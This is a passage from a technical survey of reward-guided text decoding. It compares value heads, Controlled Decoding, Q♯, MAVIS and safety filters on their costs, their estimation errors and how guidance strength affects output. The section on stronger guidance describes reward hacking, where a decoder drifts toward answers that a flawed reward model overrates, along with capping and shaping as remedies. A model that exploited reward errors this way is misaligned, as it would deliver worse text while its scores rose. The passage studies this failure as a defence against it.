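| Level | Direct test | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Variance of the head's errors across candidates, at the β used for decoding | Value Augmented Sampling: squared error on held-out prefixes |
| Ranking | How often the head and the teacher choose the same token or answer | Controlled Decoding: accuracy on pairs of finished answers |
| Next-token distributions | KL divergence between the two decoders on the same prefixes | None |
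| Finished texts | The teacher's reward and a judge's direct comparison | RAD-Q against RAD; the 2026 value head and RE-Control against ARGS |

The published results for the first two levels are only partial substitutes. Value Augmented Sampling reports an error that combines differences between prefixes with differences between candidates, and only the differences between prefixes cancel at decoding. Even so, a lower error was associated with a higher reward.

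Mudgal and colleagues call their accuracy test a necessary but not sufficient sanity check. It compares the scorer with human labels, not with the reward model the scorer learned from. CD-Q is 63.1 per cent accurate and the reward model 70.9 per cent, so the two could agree on anywhere from 34 to 92 per cent of pairs.

Pairwise agreement also counts every misordered pair equally, even when the mistake doesn't change which answer is chosen. Suppose the teacher gives four answers rewards of 3.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. A head that swaps either the top two or the bottom two still gets five of the six pairs right, but only swapping the top two changes the chosen answer, which loses 2.0 points of reward. For best-of-N, the reward lost by following the head's choice is therefore the better measure.

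None of the results so far include the KL divergence between a head's decoder and its teacher's, although it would be easy to measure with RAD-Q. One thousand continuations of 20 tokens contain 20,000 prefixes, and scoring 20 candidates after each takes 400,000 evaluations of RAD's small reward model, compared with 100 million for a single setting of RAD in the standard toxicity test. The prefixes should come from both decoders, since a head may match its teacher on the teacher's text but then generate text on which the two differ.

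If the teacher gives arbitrary scores to unfinished answers, a flaw described in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, then token-by-token agreement with it is the wrong goal. The reward of the finished answer is a better target.

### Comparing costs fairly

Papers disagree on how many scorer calls Controlled Decoding makes. Mudgal and colleagues count one per generated token. Rashid and colleagues, in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, count one for each candidate, and Troshin and colleagues also class the method as V-style. The difference matters for the FaRMA timings, in which Controlled Decoding was far slower than FaRMA, because a version with one output per vocabulary token would presumably take about as long as FaRMA.

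Training compute is easy to leave out because users never see it. For HH-RLHF, RE-Control's training data consisted of 161,000 generated answers, each scored by a reward model about as large as the generator. Generating and scoring them took roughly as much compute as 322,000 generator passes over an answer. At 30 updates per token, editing uses about 9.7 fewer passes per answer than scoring ten candidates per token with that reward model. It therefore makes up for the compute used on its training data after about 33,000 answers of the same length, ignoring prompts and the fitting of the network. A company might serve that many answers in an hour, while a researcher testing an idea might never generate that many. Fine-tuning also has overhead that users don't see. Rashid and colleagues note that PPO has to load two extra models during training and DPO one, whereas training a reward model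 needs none.

Memory use needs to be measured separately, because storing hidden states takes up memory only during training, while a second language model occupies memory for as long as the service runs.

Latency and throughput can favour different methods. If a model writes a token every 20 milliseconds, a user of best-of-N waits 20 seconds before seeing any of a 1,000-token answer. With blocks of 32 tokens, the wait is about 0.6 seconds plus scoring time.

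Batch size can also change the ranking. A GPU serving one user spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so it can score 20 candidates together in little more time than one. A GPU already busy with many users has no such spare capacity, so scoring extra candidates takes extra time. Speed tests should therefore use the same batch size for every method, which RE-Control's main timings do not, and should include both small and large batches.

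The baselines also need the same amount of computation. In one experiment with answer length as the reward, Mudgal and colleagues gave block selection and best-of-N on top of a DPO model the same number of parallel answers (4, 8 or 16). Block selection did better each time. But it used about twice the computation, because its scorer was as large as the generator, while best-of-N could measure length without running a second model.

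A Q-style head on the generator's hidden states adds about 2 per cent to the computation. Best-of-N can't be run on that budget, because even N = 2 doubles the generated text. The natural baseline is instead a better prompt, which adds a few tokens. Among the heads that steer text, only RE-Control has been compared with better prompting, and the results were mixed.

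## Where the approximation breaks down

A head that adds 2 per cent to the computation may still fail to lead the decoder to better text. The head may estimate the wrong quantity, the guided text may differ from the text it was trained on, or strong guidance may favour text that the head wrongly scores highly. Most of the evidence comes from scorers that are separate from the language model, but the same problems apply to heads, which often have less capacity to deal with them.

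### Why the average reward can mislead

Many value functions, including those of Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling, predict the average reward of the endings the generator would produce. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Q♯* that this is the wrong quantity for the usual objective. Averages can favour the wrong token or, as in the first section's example, treat two tokens alike when the exact rule prefers one.

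Suppose token A always leads to a reward of 0.6. Token B leads to a choice between an ending worth 1 and an ending worth 0, and the generator picks each half the time. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, so a decoder that uses averages favours A. The value that the exact rule needs, already used to assess FaRMA, is

V*(s) = (1/β) · log( average of exp(β · r) over the generator's endings )

For A this is 0.6 at every β. For B at β = 10 it is

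(1/10) · log( 0.5 · e¹⁰ + 0.5 · e⁰ ) = 0.93

Later guidance can steer B's text to the good ending, and the missing 0.07 is the KL penalty for that steering. Raising the probability of the good ending from one half to nearly one produces a KL divergence of about log 2, or 0.69 nats, which the objective divides by β.

The next table assumes that the generator gives A and B equal probability and that a single later token decides between B's endings.

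| β | Probability of B, using averages | Expected reward | Probability of B, using V* | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.999 | 1.00 |

When guidance uses averages, the reward falls as guidance gets stronger, even though the reward is correct and the value function makes no errors. Anyone who saw only the reward curve might blame over-optimisation. The exact rule moves further from the generator than averages do, by 1.21 nats compared with 0.30 at β = 10, but it still scores higher on the objective after the divergence penalty is subtracted, at 0.86 compared with 0.68.

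Zhou and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the left branch always gives a reward of 0.1, while the right branch gives 1 with a probability of 5 per cent and otherwise 0. As β grows, a decoder that uses averages always goes left and gets 0.1, while one that uses the exact rule goes right and gets 1. Zhou and colleagues also prove that using averages can cause a larger KL divergence if the generator rarely goes left. However, their formula counts only the choice between the branches. Reaching the ending with reward 1 adds log 20, or about 3 nats, to the divergence, so the total is larger with averages only if the generator goes left less than about 5 per cent of the time.

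### Predicting the whole distribution of rewards

Q♯ trains its scorer to predict how likely each possible reward is, and the decoder computes V* from those probabilities. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the scorer needs only one number per token, the probability p that the generator's ending will be right. The decoder then multiplies the token's probability by

1 − p + p · e^β

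For other rewards, the scorer divides the reward range into bins and predicts a probability for each. It is trained by ordinary classification on the rewards that finished answers received, whereas CD-Q and ILQL use their own estimates as targets. The predicted distribution doesn't depend on β, so one trained scorer works at any guidance strength.

A reversal like the one between A and B can't happen with a right-or-wrong reward, because a higher p means a higher score under both rules. The rules still differ in how strongly they favor the better of two tokens. The table shows the factor by which each rule multiplies the odds of the better token at β = 10.

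| Chances of a right answer | Using averages | Using V* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 55 | 1.8 |

Using averages produces a very large preference between two tokens that are both likely to succeed, but almost none between two that are both unlikely to succeed. As β grows, the exact rule approaches π · p, the Bayes' rule weighting that FUDGE uses, and its divergence levels off. A decoder that uses averages instead approaches always choosing the token with the highest p.

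Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on mathematics with β = 10, using Controlled Decoding with averages as the baseline. The generators were frozen, but the scorer was a separate 1-billion-parameter Llama rather than a head.

| Generator and test | Unguided | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | KL, Controlled Decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
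| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

The accuracy gaps are small, and each figure on the 500 MATH problems has a sampling error of about 2 points. The difference in divergence is much clearer and fits the table of odds above. When Zhou and colleagues varied β on GSM8K, Controlled Decoding's divergence grew quickly and its accuracy eventually fell below the unguided generator's, while Q♯ stayed stable. Users of Q♯ therefore have less need to search for the right β.

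Part of Q♯'s advantage comes from how it is trained. On validation problems, replacing the classification loss with squared error lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2 points on MATH. Training on only one prefix from each sampled ending, instead of all of them, lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

Averages are sometimes good enough. In another experiment, a model was given the connections of a star-shaped graph and had to write the path from the centre to a given end point. Ordinary training had taught it to pick an arm at random. Two methods that change the model's weights, REINFORCE and a variant of DPO, did no better than random guessing. Guidance with Q♯ brought accuracy close to 100 per cent, and guidance with averages did about as well.

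### What the average reward is right for

The Controlled Decoding rule is optimal for the tokenwise problem described in the first section, and the paper never claimed that it solves the sequence-level problem. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, restate the tokenwise problem as finding the next-token distribution closest to π under which the average of V is at least c. The solution is the same rule, except that the guidance strength depends on the prefix. It is zero if the average under π is already at least c, and otherwise just large enough to raise the average to c. They also prove that if a decoder meets this constraint at every token, the average reward of its finished answers is at least c.

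That guarantee makes averages attractive for safety, but the constraint is stricter than necessary. In the example with A and B, a level of 0.6 forces the decoder to choose A every time, even though it could do far better by choosing B and then steering.

The average reward describes what happens if guidance stops after the current token, while V* describes what happens if perfect guidance continues. With a real scorer, guidance continues but is imperfect, so the value lies between the two. If later guidance would find B's good ending with probability q, B's expected reward is q, and B is the better choice only when q is above 0.6. The average might therefore be the safer estimate for a weak head.

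V* is also harder to learn than the average reward. Carleton and colleagues object that Q♯ depends on finding good endings in the generator's own text, where they may be rare. Suppose one ending in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. At β = 10, the correct value of V* is 0.31. A sample of 100 endings has a 90 per cent chance of containing no good ones, which gives an estimate of 0, while a sample with one good ending gives 0.54. The estimates of the average reward in the same two cases are 0 and 0.01, so they vary much less with which endings are sampled.

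A head could be trained with Q♯'s loss without slowing down decoding. With a right-or-wrong reward, it would be much like DIRECTOR's classifier, which also predicts a probability for every next token. But it is unclear whether a frozen hidden state contains enough information to predict the eventual reward well, and experiments with a separate 1-billion-parameter scorer can't settle this.

### Guided text is unlike the training text

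Value Augmented Sampling and RE-Control both train their scorers on unguided answers and then use them on guided ones. If the generator opens 1 per cent of its answers with a question and guidance raises this to 50 per cent, half the answers the scorer evaluates are of a kind that made up 1 per cent of its training data.

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (ACL 2026) addresses this by retraining the value function on guided text. The experimental details below come from its preprint, *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The first round of training works as in CD-FUDGE, with four sampled answers per prompt. The resulting value function then guides the frozen generator at β = 2 to produce new answers. The reward model scores these answers, and training continues on them.

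The guided round can be repeated, though Liu and colleagues normally stop after two rounds of training in total. The value function is again a separate model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama with a linear layer on top. In dialogue, with block-by-block search and an 8-billion-parameter generator, the average reward was 2.82 after one round, about 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. Value Augmented Sampling reached about 2.7. Adding a fifth unguided answer per prompt helped only slightly, so the second round's gain probably comes from the guided text and not just from more data.

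Retraining helped much less in summarisation. The reward rose from 3.2 without guidance to 4.25 after one round and 4.3 after two, so retraining contributed about 5 per cent of the total improvement. In dialogue, GPT-4 rated the final method's answers above the unguided generator's in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 68.5 per cent for Value Augmented Sampling and 72.5 per cent for DPO. The higher rewards therefore seem to reflect better answers.

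What the scorer learns from retraining depends on whether the guided decoder or the unguided generator finishes the training answers. In Q♯'s later rounds, the guided decoder writes each answer up to a random point, and the unguided generator writes the rest. The scorer sees new prefixes but still predicts what the unguided generator would do, as its formula for V* requires. A second round raised validation accuracy by 1.2 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH, and further rounds brought no major improvement.

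In Evolutionary Guided Decoding, the guided decoder writes the whole answer, so the scorer learns what happens if guidance continues. In the example with A and B, guided decoding nearly always reaches B's good ending, so retraining raises the estimate for B from 0.5 to almost 1. This corrects much of the error from using averages, provided the decoder still chooses B often enough to collect examples. It does so 27 per cent of the time at β = 10 but would do so only about once in 22,000 attempts at β = 100, so a first round with very strong guidance would leave the error uncorrected.

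### Retraining in MAVIS

MAVIS also trains on text that the guided decoder generates from start to finish. Carleton and colleagues built it for users who want to balance several preferences, with a separate TinyLlama value model for each preference. To reduce noise, they collect training answers as a tree, in which the decoder generates several continuations of a prompt, then several continuations of each of those, and so on. A finished answer gets its reward, and an unfinished one gets the mean value of its branches.

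An optional penalty lowers the value of text that has drifted far from the generator. The objective penalises this divergence, but a model that predicts only reward does not account for it. Carleton and colleagues prove that each round improves the decoder, or leaves it unchanged, if the value function is exact. Their proof covers an idealised setting with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards, so it motivates using the method with a trained model more than it guarantees improvement.

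With a frozen 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 as the generator, MAVIS used four rounds for helpfulness, three for harmlessness and two for humour. Its final helpfulness reward was 2.31, compared with 2.10 for a generator fine-tuned with PPO, both at about 18 nats of divergence. For harmlessness, MAVIS scored 2.66 and PPO 2.46, both at 4 to 5 nats. The humour rewards were almost equal, but MAVIS diverged by only 3.8 nats, compared with 10.4 for PPO.

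The comparison is somewhat biased towards MAVIS, because Carleton and colleagues kept adding rounds until it beat the baselines on the test prompts at a similar or lower divergence. With only 100 test prompts, stopping at that point can make a chance result look like a real lead. It would be fairer to choose the number of rounds on one set of prompts and report results on another.

Retraining also uses up some of the compute that guided decoding saves. For two preferences with a 13-billion-parameter generator, collecting the data and training the value models took about 19.3 GPU-hours, while PPO took just under 17. A head should take less compute to retrain, since there is far less to train. With a Q-style head, generating the guided text would also take little compute. RE-Control, the closest of the head designs, stops after a single round.

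A value function can work better when trained on another model's answers, even if they are less similar to the text it will score. Liu and colleagues tested a safety-trained Llama-3 on 200 harmful questions disguised to get past its safety training, and 92.9 per cent of its answers were safe. A value function trained on the model's own answers raised this to 96.1 per cent, and one trained on the answers of an uncensored version raised it to 97.5 per cent. The gap is small, but the second value function also did better when guiding the uncensored model, raising its score from 65.3 per cent to 86.2, compared with 81.0 for the first. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the uncensored model's answers are more varied. A value function can hardly learn to recognise harmful text if its training data contain almost none. A head on a frozen model could also learn from another model's answers,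 since the frozen model can process any text, but its training targets would then be based on how that other model's answers end.

### A filter that tolerates the difference

Einbinder and colleagues avoid retraining by changing how the decoder uses the scores. Their evidence comes from a trained head, a three-layer network on the frozen generator's hidden states. It predicts V, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the generator continues by itself. A language model labelled the training answers safe or unsafe.

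At each step, the decoder discards every token whose V is below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. With c = 0.5, the decoder discards the second token and rescales the others to 0.71 and 0.29. The ratio between those two stays the same, whereas exponential guidance would change it too.

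In practice, the decoder draws candidates from π and keeps the first acceptable one. If none is acceptable, it takes the one with the highest value. The head is V-style, so each candidate needs a forward pass through the trunk, but the pass for the accepted token also produces the hidden state that the generator needs for its next step. A decoder that tested candidates one at a time would therefore waste passes only on rejected tokens. Einbinder and colleagues draw candidates in batches and report using an amount of compute comparable to the other guided methods they tested.

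They distinguish V, the probability of a safe answer if the unguided generator finishes the text, from V^q, the probability if an altered decoder q finishes it. In the example, the generator has a 73 per cent chance of finishing safely. Filtering this one token raises the chance to 87 per cent, and filtering later tokens can only raise it further. They prove the general result by working backwards from the end of the answer, using the fact that removing options below the threshold never lowers the average of those that remain. For this filter, the unguided value is therefore a conservative estimate, because it is a lower bound on the true one.

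The proof assumes that V is exact. A head may still overestimate the safety of an unusual prefix that only guided text would reach.

Another result limits how often the filter interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway. If p is the chance that the generator answers a prompt safely, the share of safe answers the filter interrupts is at most

c/(1 − c) · ( average of (1 − p)/p )

With p = 0.9 for every prompt, the limit is 11 per cent at c = 0.5 and 2.8 per cent at c = 0.2. This bound also requires exact values. As a practical substitute, Einbinder and colleagues run the head on held-out safe answers and choose the threshold that gives the interruption rate they want. This works even though the head was not trained on guided text, because all text before the first interruption is unguided. In their tests, the actual rate stayed close to the chosen one.

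With the same head and at the same level of safety, the filter kept answers closer to the unguided ones than ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS did. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar or slightly better. The Llama model that labelled the training answers also judged the results, so these tests couldn't show where the head had learned that model's mistakes.

Another test added random noise to the head's estimates. The table shows the percentage of harmless answers without noise and with the strongest noise, which had twice the standard deviation of the estimates.

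| Dataset | Unguided | Filter | Controlled Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 93.5 → 94.5 | 90.5 → 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 93.5 → 87.5 | 79.5 → 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 88.5 → 87.0 |

The filter evidently tolerates a noisy head, but the test by Einbinder and colleagues doesn't establish that it tolerates noise better than Controlled Decoding does. They take the filter's lead in 14 of 15 comparisons across all noise levels as a sign of robustness. But the filter also led without noise, and on two of the three datasets it lost more than Controlled Decoding as noise increased. Controlled Decoding ran at β = 0.2, where values between 0 and 1 can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22, so its head had little influence for noise to disturb.

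### When stronger guidance makes the text worse

Even a scorer that predicts the right quantity on the right text can do harm if the reward itself is wrong. Suppose a reward model gives good answers a score of 3 and poor ones 0, but mistakenly gives a rare kind of nonsense 10. The generator writes nonsense once in 10,000 answers and divides the rest about equally between good and poor. The exact rule then produces this mixture:

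| β | Highest score allowed | Good answers | Nonsense | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 0.01% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 79% | 17% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 99.7% | 0.02% | 3.0 |

The guiding reward model's score and the share of good answers both rise from β = 0 to β = 1. At β = 2 the score is highest, but almost every answer is nonsense, so measuring only that score would not reveal the collapse.

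The last row shows why capping rewards helps. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, guidance can multiply an answer's probability by at most exp(β · B), and the KL divergence can't exceed β · B nats. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of this form in their work on reward shaping and use B to control how far the text may drift. They also report that reward hacking, where poor answers get high scores, occurs in guided decoding and that a cap can effectively reduce it.

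A cap works only on scores that are too high. If the reward model gave a common kind of bad answer a score of 3, that answer would still count as good. A low cap can also erase real differences between good answers. Wang and colleagues therefore stress that the rewards below the cap need shaping too, and they used a per-prompt threshold to do this when improving their Controlled Decoding head.

In their motivating example, a generator gives a politically slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. At β = 1, guidance with these rewards raises the neutral answer to 23 per cent. If shaping changes the rewards to 0 and 3, the neutral answer reaches 69 per cent. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so keeping the original rewards and setting β = 3 gives the same result. Either way, the divergence from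 the unguided generator rises from 0.07 to 1.0 nats. Unlike a single larger β, shaping can adjust the strength of guidance for each prompt and limit the effect of extreme scores.

The cap has to apply to both the rewards used to train a head and the head's output. Training on capped rewards teaches the head to predict values below B, but a linear output can still exceed B on unfamiliar text. Clipping the output or passing it through a logistic function restores the bound. A scorer that predicts the probability of a correct answer is already bounded.

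### Choosing among more answers than the scorer can handle

Best-of-N has a similar limit, with N in place of β. Suppose the quality of ordinary answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer ranks them perfectly. A fraction ε of answers are worthless, but the scorer puts them above everything else. If the sample contains one of them, best-of-N returns it. The expected quality is

(1 − ε)^N · N/(N + 1)

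The expected quality of the chosen answer is the chance that none of the N answers is worthless, multiplied by the expected quality of the best of N ordinary answers. If each answer has a probability ε of one in a thousand of being worthless, the result is 0.93 for N = 16, 0.94 for N = 32, 0.92 for N = 64 and 0.37 for N = 1,000. The best N is roughly 1/√ε, or about 32.

If a head overrates four times as many worthless answers as its teacher, its best N is only half as large. An N that suits the reward model may therefore be too large for the head. The problem is also easy to miss because quality changes slowly near its peak. It hardly changes between N = 16 and N = 64, so a test over that range wouldn't reveal the loss of quality at N = 1,000.

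### Inherited errors and new ones

A head that imitates a reward model can be wrong in two ways:

head's score − true quality = (head's score − teacher's score) + (teacher's score − true quality)

The last term is the error the head inherits from the reward model. If the reward model favours long answers, it does so throughout the training data, and even a simple head will learn that bias. Rare mistakes are harder to copy. If the reward model overrates a kind of nonsense that occurs once in 10,000 answers, a training set of 5,000 ordinary answers has a 61 per cent chance of containing no examples of it, so the head may not learn to overrate it too. This is one way a student can produce better text than its teacher, as the distilled RAD-Q did on sentiment.

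The other term is the error the head adds. This error can come from limited training, hidden states that lack the relevant information, the rank limit of linear Q-style heads and, in RE-Control, edited hidden states that no text produces. A head that copies its teacher's token-by-token scores also repeats any mistakes the teacher makes in ranking unfinished answers.

The effect of score errors grows with β, as the previous section showed for KL divergence. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if no token's score is off by more than e, the errors can shift the probability of any set of tokens under exponential guidance by at most tanh(β · e/2). For errors of up to 0.01, this limit is 5 percentage points at β = 10 and 46 points at β = 100. By contrast, errors of this size affect their filter only through tokens whose values lie within 0.01 of the threshold.

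Tracking the head's prediction, the teacher's score for the finished answer, and an independent judge's rating as the guidance strength β increases can separate the head's errors from the teacher's. If the head's prediction rises while the teacher's score falls, the decoder is exploiting the head's mistakes, or the head predicts the wrong quantity. If both rise but the judge's rating falls, the decoder is exploiting the teacher's mistakes.

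The summarisation tests by Liu and colleagues show the first pattern for separate scorers. With FUDGE and Value Augmented Sampling, the reward began to fall once the token-level divergence passed about 0.4, but with their retrained value function it kept rising. The reward model that supplied the training scores also graded the summaries, so its mistakes can't explain the decline. Something similar happened in Q♯'s GSM8K test, where Controlled Decoding fell below the unguided generator even though the reward was the actual correctness of the answer, not a reward model's score.

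Retraining reduces the head's own errors but may increase those it learns from the reward model. As guided text diverges from earlier samples, the decoder will start to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and the next round of training will teach the head to favor them. The high GPT-4 win rate after two rounds of Evolutionary Guided Decoding suggests that this problem was not yet serious at moderate guidance strengths. Further rounds would need an independent judge at each step, since the reward model's scores would rise steadily whether or not the answers improved.

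Distilling one value model into another has the opposite problem if the training text is unguided. Carleton and colleagues trained a single model with three outputs to copy their separate value models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They used text from the plain generator, though they say guided text would have made more sense. The combined model still earned more reward than averaging the weights of fine-tuned generators in five of six combinations of preferences, but they acknowledge that distillation reduced its accuracy. The same choice arises when a head learns from a larger scorer. The teacher's scores are most useful on text produced with the head's own guidance, which doesn't exist until the head has had a first round of training.
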